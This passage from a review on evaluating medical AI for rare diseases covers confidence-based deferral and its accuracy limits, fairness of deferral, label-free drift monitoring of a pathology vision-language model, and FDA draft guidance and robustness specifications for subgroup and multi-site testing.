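They begin with a limit that holds for any model. If a model is right on a share $p$ of cases and answers a share $c$, its accuracy on the answered cases can't exceed

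$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{p}{c}\right),$$

because choosing which answers to show doesn't create any new correct ones. Eight small language models put the right diagnosis first in at most 4.6% of ultra-rare cases. Even if their confidence ranked every case perfectly, answering only the top 10% would give an accuracy of at most 46%. Three configurations of larger DeepSeek models were right on 15.8% to 22.4%, which removes this limit at 10% coverage.

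The language models' stated confidence was far too high on ultra-rare diseases. How well it separated right answers from wrong ones ranged from barely at all to an AUC of 0.90. Confidence can therefore be badly calibrated on rare cases and still help decide which ones to defer.

The choice of confidence score mattered as well. Exomiser, which clinicians use, ranked the right answer first in 13.3% of ultra-rare cases. In the tenth of cases with the largest gap between its first and second candidates' scores, it was right 29.0% of the time, while selecting a tenth by top score alone did not give reliable results. Anything that raises or lowers all of a patient's candidate scores equally leaves the gap unchanged. In separate tests on document search and on linking medical terms to a database, this made the gap a poor guide to whether the list contained a right answer. Image classifiers have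 a similar problem with diseases outside their list of labels, as the example of small-cell carcinoma showed.

The accuracy limit also applies to images, but the results on confidence may not. An image model would need its own test, and proving it safe could take many patients. Jiang and colleagues estimate that certifying 80% accuracy at 10% coverage would require about 26,600 ultra-rare cases.

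Deferral can also be unfair or cause harm. In Jiang and colleagues' sample, none of the 217 patients with one or two recorded findings qualified for a confident answer, compared with 24.6% of patients with more than fifteen. Yet the system was almost as accurate for patients with one or two findings (19.4%) as for those with eight to eleven (24.0%). Jiang and colleagues also cite a study in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when a model's output was withheld than when they had no model, because they took the missing output as a sign that nothing was wrong. A deferred case therefore needs a clear message that the model hasn't assessed it.

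### Monitoring without labels

After a hospital starts using a model, the correct diagnoses may arrive months later or never, so developers look for warning signs in the images and in the model's predictions. Guan and Zhou (2026) compared these two kinds of warning signs in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*. They ran PathGen-CLIP, a model trained on images and text, on lymph-node tiles from the Camelyon collection. The three hospitals that share a scanner model served as the reference, and the other two as the new sites.

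The images from both new hospitals differed greatly from the reference on every measure, and two of the measures were about 25 times their normal variation. But AUC fell at only one hospital, by about 0.25, and rose slightly at the other. The Mahalanobis distance was about twice as large at the hospital where the model still worked. A shift in the images is therefore a reason to check a model but weak evidence that it has failed.

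Confidence followed performance better. Guan and Zhou calculated

$$\text{index} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - 0.5| ,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of tumour for tile $i$. The index is 0 if every prediction is undecided and 1 if every prediction is certain. It fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where AUC dropped and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other. They present this for 20 batches of 5,000 tiles from each hospital, but the batches all come from the same two hospitals, so the evidence amounts to two cases.

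Every batch was also half tumour and half normal, which a clinic can't arrange. Suppose the index is 0.90 on normal tiles and 0.60 on tumour tiles. If the share of tumour tiles falls from 50% to 10%, the overall index rises from 0.75 to 0.87, even though the model hasn't improved.

Such an index is almost useless for rare cases. If a rare type accounts for one tile in a thousand, a batch of 5,000 has five. Even if the model went from complete certainty to complete indecision on all five, the index would fall by only 0.001. If the model became certain of the wrong answer instead, the index wouldn't change. Detecting that failure requires confirmed diagnoses. A hospital that sees three such patients a year would need ten years to collect 30, so hospitals would have to combine their results.

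### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

In January 2025, the US medical device regulator, the FDA, published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that covers many of these points. It warns that results for the total population can mask poor performance in some subgroups. It recommends that developers:

- give a confidence interval with every performance estimate;
- report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and equipment, and for each threshold where this applies;
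- write the subgroup plan in advance and account for multiple tests;
- generally test on sites that did not supply development data;
- tell users about known limitations, for example that the training data included few patients with a rare form of the disease.

The draft sets modest statistical requirements for subgroups. A subgroup has to be large enough for a reliable test only if the developer makes a specific claim about it. Otherwise the draft calls for "reasonable numbers of patients", without giving a figure. A group of 30 with an interval from 0.74 to 0.97 might be enough.

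The draft also says that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. Three sites can show that performance varies but may well miss a problem. If a model fails at one hospital in five, there is a 51% chance that it fails at none of three randomly chosen hospitals.

The draft suggests monitoring plans that track changes in patients, disease frequency and input data. But the FDA generally doesn't require such a plan for devices cleared as equivalent to an existing one. It can require one for new types of device or as a condition of full approval.

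None of this is binding. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the FDA had made finalising the guidance a priority for fiscal year 2027, so the guidance was still a draft then.

The draft refers developers to three guidelines written by researchers for designing and reporting clinical studies. SPIRIT-AI covers trial protocols, CONSORT-AI covers trial reports, and DECIDE-AI covers early clinical evaluations of decision-support systems.

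In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) looked at over 50 biomedical foundation models, including language models. They found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them, and tests on data from external sites for only 9.8%. They argue that laws such as the EU's AI Act are too general to guide developers' choice of tests, and propose that developers write a specification for each task before testing. Their example, for a system that drafts MRI reports, covers scanners from the four largest manufacturers and common imaging artefacts, and allows the system to refuse poor-quality images. A specification could also include rare diseases, with a minimum number of cases for each.

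Regulators may come to rely more on monitoring. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI. The paper is not draft guidance and sets no requirements, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), but it raises the possibility that manufacturers will have to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could resolve that uncertainty within months for common diseases, but patients with a cancer that each hospital sees three times a year would bear it for much longer unless the hospitals shared their results.
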